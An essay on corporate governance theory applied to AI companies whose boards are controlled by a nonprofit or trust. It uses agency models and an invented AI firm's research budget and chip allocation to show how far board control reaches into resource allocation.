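# Board oversight and managerial control of resources: what corporate governance theory predicts for AI companies controlled by a nonprofit or trust

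## What boards decide and what managers decide

Corporate governance is the mix of law, contract and custom that determines who may make which decisions in a company and who checks them. Much of it concerns how decisions are split between the board of directors, a small group that meets several times a year, and the managers, who run the business day to day. This split has drawn new interest because a nonprofit or trust can choose most of the board at a few AI companies, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors usually have that power. How much it lets the nonprofit or trust influence the use of money, computing power and staff depends first on what boards decide in ordinary companies.

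A business corporation is a legal device for pooling investors' money under common management. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, find the same five features in almost every large firm in the market economies. The corporation is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Its shareholders have limited liability, so if the firm fails they lose only what they put in, and its lenders cannot claim their other assets. They can sell their shares. They own the firm, which means they have the right to control it, mostly by voting for directors, and the right to its net earnings. They leave management to a board, because thousands of shareholders who change from day to day could never agree on ordinary business decisions. The board appoints a chief executive, the most senior manager, who directs the other executives. Some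 executives may also sit on the board. Directors with no job in the company are called outside directors.

Delegation on this scale creates an agency problem. One party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, but wants something somewhat different and knows more about the work than the principal can easily find out. An executive who enjoys running a large firm may overpay for a competitor. A head of research may continue a favourite project for a year too long. In both cases the shareholders bear most of the loss. Contracts help, but nobody can write one that covers every case, and enforcing them costs money. Economists define agency costs as the expense of drafting, monitoring and guaranteeing such contracts, plus the losses that remain because perfect enforcement would cost more than it saved.

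### The four steps of a decision

The standard account of how organisations contain this problem comes from two economists. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps:

- *initiation*, in which someone draws up a proposal for using resources or for a contract;
- *ratification*, in which someone chooses which proposals will go ahead;
- *implementation*, in which someone carries out the chosen proposals;
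- *monitoring*, in which someone measures how well the people responsible performed, and rewards them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as "decision management" because the same people usually do both. They call ratification and monitoring "decision control." At the top of a company, executives are responsible for decision management and the board for decision control.

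The separation only prevents one person from holding exclusive rights both to manage and to control the same decision. Someone can still manage some decisions and control others. A head of research, for example, might approve her team leaders' projects and submit her own budget request to the chief executive.

Fama and Jensen explain why organisations divide decisions this way by starting with the people who bear the financial consequences. They call them residual claimants, meaning those entitled to what is left after the organisation has paid everyone to whom it promised a fixed sum. In a corner bakery, the owner is the residual claimant and also makes the decisions, so he loses money if he orders too much flour. He alone knows which customers come on which days and which oven burns the loaves, and passing all this on would be tedious. Having a second person approve his orders would therefore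 add cost and very little protection. But the baker needs wealth and a tolerance for risk as well as skill, and because his savings are tied up in one shop, he will turn down gambles that investors with a hundred holdings would gladly fund.

In a large company, useful knowledge is scattered among engineers, salespeople and plant managers. That knowledge is hard to transfer, so the company does better to let those people propose and carry out decisions in their own areas. But they own little or none of the company and bear little of the loss when a decision goes wrong, so somebody else has to approve and review what they do. Shareholders are too numerous and mostly too inexpert to do this themselves, so they delegate it to a board.

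Fama and Jensen draw two predictions from this. Where the people who manage decisions do not bear a major share of the financial consequences, the organisation will separate decision management from decision control. Where a few people do both, they will also hold most of the residual claims, as in sole proprietorships, small partnerships and family firms. The reasoning does not depend on shares or stock markets, and Fama and Jensen extend it to large law and accounting partnerships, insurance companies owned by their policyholders, and nonprofits. In a footnote, they also apply it to start-ups, saying that outsiders who put venture capital into a small entrepreneurial firm should insist on some separation between managing and controlling its important decisions.

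The separation also recurs at every level of the organization. Team leaders make proposals to department heads, who approve and review them, and department heads make proposals to executives. Accounting and budgeting rules support this hierarchy, as does colleagues' informal knowledge of one another's work. According to Fama and Jensen, the board at the top always has the power to hire, dismiss and pay the most senior managers, and to ratify and monitor important decisions.

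Fama and Jensen support these claims with a survival argument. Organisations that deliver what customers want at the lowest price, while covering costs, outlast the others, so features common to many long-lived organisations probably help them to last. They survey different types of organisation but offer no statistical test. Because the argument relies on survival, it is fairly persuasive about forms that have competed for a century, but much less so about forms only a few years old, which competition has not yet had time to weed out. It also explains why boards and managers have separate roles, but doesn't establish how well any particular board performs its own.

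### Who sets the budget

In the theory, the board approves the annual budget, because ratifying decisions is the board's job and for most companies the budget is the largest single proposal for using resources. The common summary that boards hire and monitor while executives set budgets omits this step. Fama and Jensen never discuss approval of an annual budget specifically, but it would be hard to define "important decisions" in a way that excludes it. Armour and colleagues describe the same formal division in corporate law, in which officers initiate and execute business decisions, while the board ratifies and monitors those decisions and hires the officers.

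The shorthand is more accurate about influence, because executives write the proposals the board approves. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose an AI company is planning its research spending for the coming year.

In September the heads of eight research teams request a total of $2.9 billion. The chief executive and the finance chief think the company can afford about $2 billion, and their staff draft three plans over six weeks.

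| Spending, in millions of dollars | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models | 1,200 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Product research | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Safety research | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Shared tools and other costs | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Plan B doubles safety research by taking resources from new models. Plan C delays one large model for a year. The chief executive prefers Plan A and sends only that plan to the board. She need not be hiding anything, since a board paper that argues for three plans looks indecisive. This stage is called initiation, and the most consequential choices have been made by the time it ends.

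The plan goes to the board for ratification in December. The directors receive a paper with the $2 billion total on its first page and the four-line split in an appendix. They spend an hour on the total, asking whether the company can raise the money and what happens if revenue falls short. They could send the plan back or cap it at $1.8 billion, and because management knows this, it has probably already left the more extravagant ideas out of the paper. The directors approve the plan. They never choose between A and B, because nobody has told them that B exists. A director could usefully ask what management considered and rejected, but the answer would come from the same managers who rejected the alternatives.

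The next step is implementation. The company spends $1.4 billion of the $2 billion on renting 50,000 AI chips for the year, at $28,000 each, and Plan A assigns 5,000 of them to safety research. Every Monday a few executives meet to move chips among teams. In March the training of a new model falls behind schedule, and the executives lend 3,000 of the safety researchers' chips to that project for what they expect to be a few weeks. The safety researchers get the chips back after 26 weeks. They have lost 78,000 of their 260,000 chip-weeks, or 30% of their computing power for the year, worth $42 million.

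In the monitoring step, the finance department sends the board a quarterly comparison of spending with budget. The total matches the plan to the dollar because the company has paid the same rent for the same 50,000 chips. If the accounts charge computing power to whichever team uses it, the year-end figures will show safety research spending $158 million of its $200 million budget, which a hurried reader could mistake for savings. If the accounts hold all the chips in one central line, the loan will not appear in anything the directors read.

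All of this is consistent with Fama and Jensen's rules. They expect a board to delegate most decision management and much decision control to people inside the company, while keeping the final say over major initiatives. In the example, the chief executive controlled the Monday reassignments. The board controlled the total and, only in summary, the split among teams, but it did not control the weekly use of the chips. A company that wanted its directors to control the weekly use would need to give them different reports or require their consent for certain transfers.

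Fama and Jensen have an answer to the missing Plan B, though summaries of their work tend to omit it. They expect the board of a large public company to include several top managers, who can inform the board about each other's proposals and performance. They also expect the company to let only the board dismiss those managers. Directors can then choose among the managers' competing initiatives. In the example, a head of safety research with a board seat might well have mentioned Plan B.

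### The monitoring board

Boards in the United States have tended to go the other way, towards outsiders. The idea comes from *The Structure of the Corporation*, a 1976 book by the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg. Soderquist, in *Book Review* (1977), praises how carefully Eisenberg separated the "received legal model" of the corporation from the way companies really work. In that model, the board selected the officers, set policy and managed the business. Eisenberg thought that boards normally did none of these things, and that they depended for information on the same executives whose performance they were judging. He proposed giving boards a majority of outside directors and a smaller job that part-time directors could do, which was to monitor management. Dent, in *The Revolution in Corporate Governance, the Monitoring Board*, treats this as the moment when theorists gave up the "myth" that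 directors manage public companies.

The weak point is information. Outside directors have more independence than Fama and Jensen's insiders and know much less. Alces (2011), in *Beyond the Board of Directors*, put the time that directors of the largest multinationals gave to the job at about seventeen hours a month. The figure is old, and directors may well work longer now, but it amounts to some 200 hours a year, which a hard-working executive gets through in about a month. Gilson and Gordon (2019), in *Board 3.0*, describe the directors of a typical monitoring board as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". Such directors rely on material that management prepares and on the share price as an outside measure of how management is doing. (A company without publicly traded shares lacks even that.) When monitoring fails, Gilson and Gordon observe, lawmakers respond by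 loading more duties on to the same boards, as the United States did after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and again after the financial crisis of 2008. Their verdict on the model is that it ["simply does not scale"]

 to the businesses that boards now have to watch.

### Advice, resources and strategy

Directors do more than monitor managers. Zahra and Pearce (1989), in *Boards of Directors and Corporate Financial Performance*, combined the early research into a model of board attributes and roles. Johnson, Ellstrand and Daily (1996), in *Boards of Directors*, sorted later work into three roles: control, which means monitoring; service, which is largely advice to the chief executive; and resource dependence, which covers what directors bring in from outside, such as contacts, information and access to capital. Hillman and Dalziel (2003), in *Boards of Directors and Firm Performance*,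 connect these roles. They argue that what directors have to offer, which they call board capital, affects both how well a board monitors and what it can provide, and that directors' incentives strengthen or weaken both effects.

These other roles let directors influence resource allocation in ways that are easy to miss in the four steps. In the invented company, a director who advises the chief executive in October, while the plans are still drafts, may influence the split more than the whole board does in December. A director who brings in a large investor or a supplier of chips changes the total available. Both directors do this without a vote, but they depend on management's goodwill, because the chief executive can stop asking for advice at any time.

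Some scholars want boards to go further and help make strategy. The dispute bears directly on budgets, because one definition of a board's strategic role, quoted by Hendry and Kiel (2004) in *The Role of the Board in Firm Strategy*, is making unusual, company-wide decisions about resource allocation. Hendry and Kiel sort the literature into a passive school and an active one. On the passive view, boards approve whatever managers propose, because shareholders are too dispersed to exert pressure, managers know more than outside directors, profitable firms can fund themselves from retained earnings, executives handpick the directors, and any insiders on the board owe their careers to the chief executive. Critics reply that a board able to dismiss the chief executive has the final say, whatever it does the rest of the time. It does have the final say over who runs the company, but dismissing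 the chief executive is a clumsy way to change a particular allocation, such as where 3,000 chips are used.

Kenneth Andrews made the best argument for the active school. Around 1980, he held that directors should work with management on strategic plans, partly because of their experience. His stronger reason was that directors who understand the strategy thoroughly can monitor more easily. A director who doesn't understand why the company wants a new model cannot tell whether $1.2 billion is too much for it, and will instead ask whether spending matched the plan. Gilson and Gordon make a related case for "Board 3.0", an optional design that borrows from private equity, where investors buy whole companies and their representatives on the board study the business closely. Gilson and Gordon would give some directors the time, staff and incentives to test management's strategy, and they think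 the design suits very complex businesses in which failure would be especially damaging.

Fama and Jensen's logic implies an objection, which is that directors who help write a plan will later be reviewing their own work. Andrews seems to have recognized this problem. According to Hendry and Kiel, he wrote in 1981 that a board should review strategy and monitor the process that produces it, but leave the formulation to others. This middle position seems the most defensible. Directors can insist on seeing an alternative plan, with the reasons for and against it, without having drafted the main one. Doing so requires time and information that the typical monitoring board lacks, and either a chief executive willing to supply the information or a board willing to demand it.

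### The mission-controlled company

In the companies discussed so far, the directors answer to shareholders, who collect the profits and bear the losses. In a mission-controlled company, a nonprofit or trust with a stated purpose chooses a majority of the board. Investors may still own most of the shares and receive most of the earnings, so control and net earnings, the two parts of ownership that Armour and colleagues describe, can belong to different parties.

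An AI company controlled by a nonprofit or trust has changed who selects the directors and what those directors are meant to care about. That alone does not change who drafts the plans, who decides which of them the board sees, or who reallocates the chips from week to week. Directors with a mission might still change all three by approving different budgets, asking for different reports, or appointing executives who want what the mission requires. The value of mission control depends largely on whether they do so or whether management simply shows the same plans to different directors.

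## Formal models of authority over projects and budgets

The directors of the invented AI company had the right to choose Plan B but didn't know it existed. Economists have modeled this gap between having the right to decide and knowing enough to use it. Most of the models have only two parties and one decision, so their numbers are not real-world estimates. The models are useful for working out which remedies should give a board more influence over resources and which could backfire.

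### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the source of the central model, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Formal authority comes from an owner, a contract or the law. Real authority usually goes to whoever has the relevant information. In the paper's example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever their divisions propose.

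The model has one principal and one agent, here a board and a manager, since Aghion and Tirole include a board and its management among their examples. The manager looks into several possible projects that seem identical at first. The company can carry out at most one, and some would do so much harm that nobody would pick a project at random.

The board's favourite project earns it a profit of B. The manager's favourite gives her a private benefit of b, which might be better career prospects, new skills or less work. If the company carries out the manager's favourite, the board receives αB on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, is called congruence. Similarly, the manager receives βb on average from the board's favourite, where β is also between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that both sides prefer the same one.

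The board and the manager then investigate the projects. The board has probability E of learning what every project would yield, and the manager has probability e. Otherwise, each learns nothing. Either can raise its probability by working harder, but the effort required, C(E) for the board and c(e) for the manager, rises more and more steeply. The manager then makes a recommendation and the board decides.

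An informed board picks its own favourite whatever the manager recommends. An uninformed board approves the proposal of an informed manager, because on average that beats doing nothing, while overriding her blindly could be disastrous. If neither side has learned anything, the company does nothing. The board's expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − C(E)

and the manager's is

Eβb + (1 − E)eb − c(e).

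In the board's payoff, EB comes from decisions the board makes itself. The term (1 − E)eαB comes from projects the board rubber-stamps when it knows nothing and the manager knows something. Those projects are worth αB to the board on average.

How hard will each side work? Suppose the board raises E slightly while e stays the same. It gains B in the extra cases where it becomes informed, but gives up the eαB it would have received in those cases by trusting the manager. It should continue until the net gain equals the cost of the last bit of effort, which is C′(E):

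(1 − αe)B = C′(E).

The manager does the same sum. Her research gets her b only when the board is uninformed, so she continues until

(1 − E)b = c′(e).

The second equation shows why closer oversight reduces initiative. When the board is informed, it chooses its own favourite project, and the manager's research makes no difference to the outcome. A higher E makes that more likely, so the left side falls. Because c′(e) rises with e, the manager then chooses a lower e. Similarly, the board's equation implies that the board investigates less when the manager is more congruent or better informed.

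This result applies to the search for projects, not to every kind of oversight. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring of embezzlement or tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and closer checks improve behaviour. The invented company had problems of both kinds. Drafting Plan B took initiative, which meddling directors might have discouraged. The loan of 3,000 chips departed from a split that the board had approved, and a monthly report on chip use could have deterred it without discouraging initiative.

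### A worked example

As an illustration, let B = 1, and suppose the board is informed about one project in ten (E = 0.1), the manager is informed about eight in ten (e = 0.8), and the two prefer the same project half the time (α = 0.5). Before effort costs, the board's payoff is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46, of which 0.36 comes from approving the manager's proposals.

| Case | E | e | α | Board's payoff before effort costs |
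|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Better-aligned executive | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.748 |
| Better-informed board, manager's effort unchanged | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Better-informed board, manager's effort falls | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.52 |

The last row assumes that the manager's disutility of effort rises with the square of e, which makes e proportional to 1 − E. As a result, e falls from 0.8 to 0.62, and the board loses about half of what it gained by being better informed. The board would need to be informed about 71% of the time to reach 0.748 through information alone.

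On these numbers, choosing a better-aligned executive is far more effective than tripling what the board knows, partly because the example raises α by 0.4 and E by only 0.2. Per unit, at the starting point, congruence is worth (1 − E)e = 0.72 and board information is worth 1 − αe = 0.6, provided the manager's effort stays the same. Once her effort responds, the value of board information drops to 0.2 per unit. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how much oversight discourages the manager. If a research head would explore new ideas whatever the board did, the two remedies would be about equally effective per unit.

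The result also depends on the manager being well informed. With e = 0.3 and her effort held fixed, a unit of congruence would be worth 0.27 and a unit of board information 0.85, because she would have few proposals worth approving without review.

The example also assumes that the board can get better alignment without giving up anything else. Aghion and Tirole take congruence as fixed, though they mention in a footnote that a principal might raise it through recruitment, training, career paths, or rules that restrict what subordinates may do. A board that insists on alignment may have to accept a less capable candidate. With α = 0.9, the new executive's e could fall to 0.44 before the board was worse off than at the start, which leaves a lot of room for that trade. But the board would have to judge α from an interview and a career history, and an executive who wants the job has good reason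 to seem congruent.

A board that trusts its executive will also check less. Suppose C(E) = 3E², so the board's best initial choice is E = 0.1. After α rises to 0.9 and both sides adjust, E falls to about 0.04. The board's payoff is then about 0.78, so it is right to check less if it has judged the executive correctly, but if it has misjudged her, its own inquiries will seldom reveal the mistake.

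The same numbers can be used to value formal authority. If the board gives the manager the right to decide, and can only suggest a project when she has found nothing, its payoff becomes eαB + (1 − e)EB, or 0.42. Keeping the right to decide is therefore worth 0.04 to the board. In general it is worth Ee(1 − α)B, because formal authority changes the outcome only when both sides are informed and disagree, which happens 4% of the time here. That gain would disappear if delegation led the manager to raise e to 0.9. Aghion and Tirole show that delegation does increase her effort, because the board can no longer overrule her.

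I think this is the model's most useful result for anyone hoping to change a company by changing who holds the legal rights.

If E were 0.5 and nothing else changed, the right to decide would be worth 0.20, five times as much. A right to decide and the information needed to use it are each worth little without the other.

### Overload, urgency and small decisions

Having too much to supervise is one of several ordinary features of board work that shift real authority to managers. Aghion and Tirole show that, in their model, a principal should always take on more subordinates than she can comfortably oversee, because being too busy makes her promise not to interfere credible. A promise to spend the time on leisure would not be credible, since she could easily break it. In their worked example, a board that could bind itself in advance would choose to be informed about 2% of the time rather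 than 10%. This suits a board whose worst outcome is a mediocre project, but it is poor advice where an unexamined proposal could do serious damage. Aghion and Tirole mostly set such cases aside by assuming that the manager's preferred project is never bad for the board.

Urgency has a similar effect. When a product will soon be obsolete, each week of investigation uses up a larger share of its useful life, so the principal investigates briefly or not at all. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. A manager whose project the board would dislike may therefore gain by submitting it late, although an alert board could treat lateness as a warning.

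A board can also let managers act first and reserve the right to stop them afterwards. Reversing a project costs money, so the board will do it only when it expects to lose more by letting the project continue. This gives managers more initiative and the board less control than requiring prior approval would. Alternatively, a board that deals with the same managers for years can build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters.

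If the only aim is to keep the manager willing to do the job, the board should retain a decision when its loss from letting the manager choose, (1 − α)B, is large compared with her loss from letting the board choose, (1 − β)b. Aghion and Tirole think this rule fits the way companies usually centralise long-term investment and delegate purchasing. It fits the chip loan less well, because it considers decisions one at a time and so misses losses that build up over many small ones. One week's loan of 3,000 chips was worth about $1.6 million, too little for the agenda of a board approving $2 billion, but 26 such weeks cost the safety researchers $42 million.

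### What a chief executive tells the board

The manager may also have information, beyond her recommendation, that would make the directors' own investigation easier, such as which three plans her staff considered. If she shares it, E rises. When sharing leads the board to become informed, she receives βb instead of the eb she could have expected from an uninformed board, so she shares the information only if β is greater than e. If β equals α, she withholds it at the starting point of the worked example, where 0.5 is less than 0.8, and shares it when congruence is 0.9. The table does not include this extra benefit of alignment.

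Adams and Ferreira (2005) build their model around this reluctance in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. The board monitors and advises the chief executive, and does both better when it knows more. Shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the company's options, often something the directors do not know, and decides whether to tell them. The directors gather their own information and choose how intensively to monitor. They impose the project they prefer if monitoring succeeds; otherwise the chief executive chooses with their advice.

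The chief executive likes the board's advice because it makes her project more valuable and leaves the choice to her. She dislikes losing control, partly because subordinates may respect her less once they learn that the board overruled her. Independent directors find monitoring less burdensome in this model, so they do more of it. Past a certain level of independence, the chief executive expects the board's interference to hurt her more than its advice would help, and she stops sharing what she knows. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board that monitors less, because she will tell it more.

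Adams and Ferreira argue that part-time directors may be unable to punish withholding information because they may not know what they are missing, as the invented company's board did not.

One remedy is to have separate boards advise and monitor the chief executive, as in several European countries where companies have a management board and a supervisory board. In the model, this removes the chief executive's reason to withhold information from her advisers. Adams and Ferreira conclude that rules requiring more board independence can harm shareholders when one board does both jobs, but not when two boards divide them. They suggest that committees of a single board might partly separate the two jobs.

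The argument assumes that the chief executive is the board's main source of information. Where other executives sit on the board, or staff report to it directly, it matters less if she withholds information. This supports Fama and Jensen's case for having insiders as directors. In this model, a board can therefore learn more either by becoming less threatening to the chief executive or by no longer depending on her alone. A board that mainly worries that her goals differ from its own should probably prefer the second option.

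### Spending limits, approval and vetoes

Budgets involve a sum of money as well as a choice of project, and a separate group of models deals with how headquarters should divide capital among its divisions. Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process*, explain budgeting rules as a response to scattered information and conflicting incentives. A division manager knows how productive capital is in her division, but wants more of it however productive it is. Headquarters can check her claims, but checking is expensive. A sensible compromise is to let her spend up to a limit without question and to investigate some of the requests for more.

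Under this compromise, some divisions get the wrong amount. For example, if a division could make good use of either $60 million or $100 million, depending on facts that only its manager knows, a rarely reviewed limit of $80 million gives her either $20 million too much or $20 million too little. Harris and Raviv find the same pattern in general, with companies underinvesting when capital is very productive and overinvesting when it is not. Their later paper, *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (1998), examines when headquarters should let a lower level divide the money among projects and over time. Headquarters should delegate more when investigation costs more, and doing so carries little risk in their model because they assume that the lower-level manager wants roughly what headquarters wants.

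Requiring approval for each project also has drawbacks. *Decision Processes, Agency Problems, and Information* (Marino and Matsusaka, 2005) compares procedures that delegate part of the decision with procedures that let the principal reject projects. Delegation leads to too many projects, while a right of rejection leads the agent to distort what she reports about their quality. If managers know that the board rejects any project with an expected return below 15%, they will submit many proposals that forecast 16%. Marino and Matsusaka conclude that the better procedure depends on how severe the conflict of interest is, how good the information is and how risky the projects are.

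In standard models of resource allocation, headquarters should sometimes refuse a project it knows to be profitable, because refusing limits slack, the money a manager obtains beyond what the work requires (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 2000). Suppose a project is worth $10 million and costs either $6 million or $9 million, with equal probability, and only the manager knows which. If headquarters will pay up to $9 million, she asks for $9 million every time and headquarters earns $1 million. If it refuses to pay more than $6 million, it earns $4 million half the time, or $2 million on average, but it loses a profitable project whenever the true cost is $9 million. A board may likewise reject a reasonable request to discourage managers from inflating later ones.

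These models differ in the powers they give the principal, which matters for boards. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed principal can implement her own project. According to *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022), boards of directors often have the power to reject proposals but not to enact new ones themselves. In the worked example, a board with only a veto gets 0.42, the same as if it handed over the decision, because rejecting the manager's second-best project leaves it with nothing in its place. To do better, the board would have to commit credibly to rejecting proposals until the manager brought the one it wanted.

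A veto is more useful where bad proposals are harmful. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, finds that a veto is better than delegation, however far apart the two sides' preferences are, if it deters the agent from submitting low-quality proposals. Such a veto might never appear in a board's minutes, because the proposals it deters are never submitted. A board can use a veto to prevent a reckless plan, but not to introduce an alternative.

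Setting only the total budget gives a board even less precise control. *Budgets under Delegation* (Terai and Glazer, 2014) studies a principal who sets a budget and an agent with different preferences who divides it among services. The hypothetical board was in much the same position. Its executives gave safety research a tenth of the money. If they kept to that proportion and the directors could change only the total, the directors would have to approve another $2 billion to get another $200 million for safety.

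### Success and pay

All these models fix the board's powers and preferences in advance. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach's *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998) instead lets the chief executive's success change the board. Directors learn about her ability from the company's results. If the results are good, she becomes hard to replace and uses some of her bargaining power to get new directors who are less independent of her. Those directors monitor her less, which makes her position safer. If the results are bad, her bargaining power falls and the board may dismiss her.

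A board can lose real authority without any change in its legal powers, just when the company seems to need supervision least. This can happen only if the chief executive has some say over who becomes a director. The same process makes boards hard to study, because a friendly board at a successful company may be the result of the success rather than its cause. In their survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest reading many results as reflecting both how companies select directors and what those directors then do.

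Pay can also align managers with a board. Aghion and Tirole extend their model to a manager who responds to money, and find that a higher reward for profit increases her real authority, because she works harder and has more proposals to make, and the board has less reason to check them. If the reward is large enough to outweigh her private benefit, she always recommends the project the board prefers. They cite General Electric in the 1980s, where headquarters left the managers of mature businesses largely alone under strict budgets and bonuses, but was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where good incentives were harder to design.

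This works only for results that the company can measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), consider an agent who divides her attention among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. When the tasks compete for her attention, a stronger reward for the measurable work draws her away from the rest. The best reward for measurable work is then weaker than it would be if that were her only task, and it may be zero, leaving her on a fixed salary. The principal can also give the two kinds of work to different people, so that a bonus for one does not reduce effort on the other.

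A bonus for releasing the new model on time would have made the March chip loan more attractive to the invented company's executives, but their pay would not have reflected the safety tests that the researchers did not run. If directors care about work that is hard to measure, a strong bonus for other work can lower the congruence between their goals and the executives' while appearing to raise it. General Electric's practice of giving hard-to-measure work direct attention looks like the better approach.

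### Where the models fit real boards badly

Nearly all of these models treat the board as one person. Aghion and Tirole briefly consider several principals who share the profit equally, each of whom hopes that another will gather the information. If ten directors with a tenth of the stake each replaced the single principal in the worked example, with the same costs and the manager's effort held at 0.8, each would be informed about 0.9% of the time. The chance that at least one was informed would be about 9%, slightly less than for a single principal. With a different cost function, ten directors could learn much more than one.

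It also assumes that the directors want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole expect the outcome to depend on the voting rule when directors disagree. If each director has a veto, proposals fail more often. Under more collegial arrangements, a manager may be able to play the directors against one another and get her way. A board divided over the company's purpose could thus have less real authority than any one of its members would have alone.

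Most of the models also assume that directors who investigate can recognise a good project. In Aghion and Tirole's version, an informed board knows every payoff exactly. Suppose instead that it picks a good project only a fraction q of the time and gains nothing otherwise. Its payoff before effort costs becomes EqB + (1 − E)eαB, and more investigation helps only if q is greater than αe. At the starting point, directors need to be right more than 40% of the time. With a well-aligned executive the threshold rises to 72%, and below that they would do better to leave her alone. That standard is hard to meet when choosing between two research programmes whose results nobody can predict. It is easier to meet on questions such as whether a team received the chips that the board approved.

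The budget models mostly describe headquarters and its divisions, so they need adjusting before they are applied to a board and its chief executive. Full-time executives with a finance department can investigate a request in ways that part-time directors cannot. Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2024) report, from a survey of finance chiefs, that top managers know about these problems in their divisions and organise budgeting to counteract them. A board facing the same problems with its chief executive has fewer tools. Sometimes the better information is also at the top. *Firm Investment and Stakeholder Choices* distinguishes "bottom-up" budgeting, in which headquarters responds to requests from better-informed units, from "top-down" budgeting, in which it allocates capital at its own discretion. In an AI company, a team leader may know best whether an experiment is promising, while the chief executive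 knows best how much computing power the company can afford. Directors would need to hear from both, but only the chief executive routinely speaks to them.

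## What the theory predicts when a nonprofit or trust controls the board

Suppose a trust gains the right to choose most of the invented AI company's directors and replaces the old ones. The new directors care about safe AI, whereas the old ones cared about profit, but the new directors receive the same board papers from the same executives. In the worked example of formal and real authority, the directors knew enough to make their own choice 10% of the time. They approved the manager's proposal without that knowledge 72% of the time, and in the remaining 18% nobody had found a project worth doing. These percentages depend only on what each side knows, so changing who elects the directors does not change them.

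The congruence between the board and its executives may well change when a new board arrives. Suppose the old board hired its executives to make money, and congruence falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The new board's payoff, measured in progress towards the mission, is then 0.316. If the directors hire a chief executive with a congruence of 0.8, the payoff rises to 0.676. To get the same payoff with the old chief executive, they would need to be informed about 57% of the time instead of 10%, even if closer oversight did not discourage her.

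### Organisations without owners

Most of the theory about boards that serve a purpose concerns nonprofits. A nonprofit can make a surplus, but the law forbids it to distribute that surplus to owners or managers. Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) explains why this ban is useful. Someone who pays for food to reach strangers abroad can't easily check how much arrived. A profit-seeking supplier could deliver less and keep the difference, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. The ban removes much of the financial reward for cheating, so the donor has more reason to trust a nonprofit. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a recent article in the Columbia Law Review, still treats his account as the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist.

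Hansmann's contract failure theory has critics. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* limits contract failure to donors, and argues that nonprofits set up to serve their own customers solve a different problem. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and objects to comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would each gain by cheating. Even if Hansmann is right, the ban on taking the surplus as profit doesn't settle which project a manager should fund.

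Fama and Jensen also start with donors. A nonprofit has no residual claimants, so donors needn't worry that shareholders will pocket their gifts, but they still have to worry about managers. Fama and Jensen therefore expect nonprofits to separate decision management from decision control, even in small organisations where one person knows everything relevant. In a performing arts group, for example, an artistic director usually chooses the performers and proposes and carries out major decisions, while a board chooses and evaluates the director.

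Nonprofit boards have few if any voting insiders, which Fama and Jensen attribute to the absence of takeovers. If the board of a listed company lets its managers run the business badly, an outsider can buy the shares and replace both. That protection lets shareholders tolerate a board full of executives. Nobody can buy a nonprofit, so a board of insiders and their nominees would give donors little assurance. Nonprofit board members are generally substantial donors who serve without pay, and they often choose their own successors. A director who keeps giving her own money or time shows other donors that she takes the job seriously.

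Keeping insiders off the board has a drawback, because Fama and Jensen relied on them to tell the board about alternatives the chief executive hadn't presented. Their account of private universities suggests a substitute. University trustees are mostly donors with little expertise in teaching or research, and they rely on reports from faculty senates and appointments committees and on reviews by outside academics. Presidents, provosts and deans generally serve fixed terms and are formally evaluated when those terms end. The trustees thus have several sources of information that the president doesn't fully control.

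A mission-controlled company has a purpose to serve, like a nonprofit, and investors with a claim on its profits, like an ordinary company. When a nonprofit controls the company, the ban on distributing profits applies only to the nonprofit, so the company can still pay dividends and give its staff shares. This brings back the conflict between a purpose and residual claimants that Fama and Jensen think the nonprofit form avoids.

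### Four predictions

We can infer four predictions about a mission-controlled company from research on ordinary companies and nonprofits, most of which was written long before the current AI companies existed.

1. Control by a nonprofit or trust shows in appointments and in vetoes over separate, visible events more than in the division of computing power or staff.
2. It reaches resource allocation mainly through the choice of executives, their pay and the reports they must make.
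3. Directors with no financial stake may monitor less, unless something else motivates them.
4. The need for outside capital and the shares that staff hold pull allocation towards revenue, whoever appoints the board.

### Prediction 1: appointments and vetoes

Boards have the most control over what they can easily see. *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* (Glaeser, 2002) argues that nonprofit boards are strongest on matters such as salaries and construction, so employees who want more from the organisation look for benefits that are harder to measure. The release of an AI model is also easy to see, since it happens on a known date and directors can ask for the safety tests beforehand. Directors would find it much harder to track day-to-day moves of chips between teams.

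In the earlier example, the right to decide was worth 0.04 to a board that was informed on 10% of releases. If the board is informed on 90% of releases and nothing else changes, the right is worth 0.36.

The directors can also veto a release more easily than a budget. If they block a new model, customers keep using the old one, which may suit the directors. But the company still has to spend money in the new year if they reject its annual budget, and management will write the next draft.

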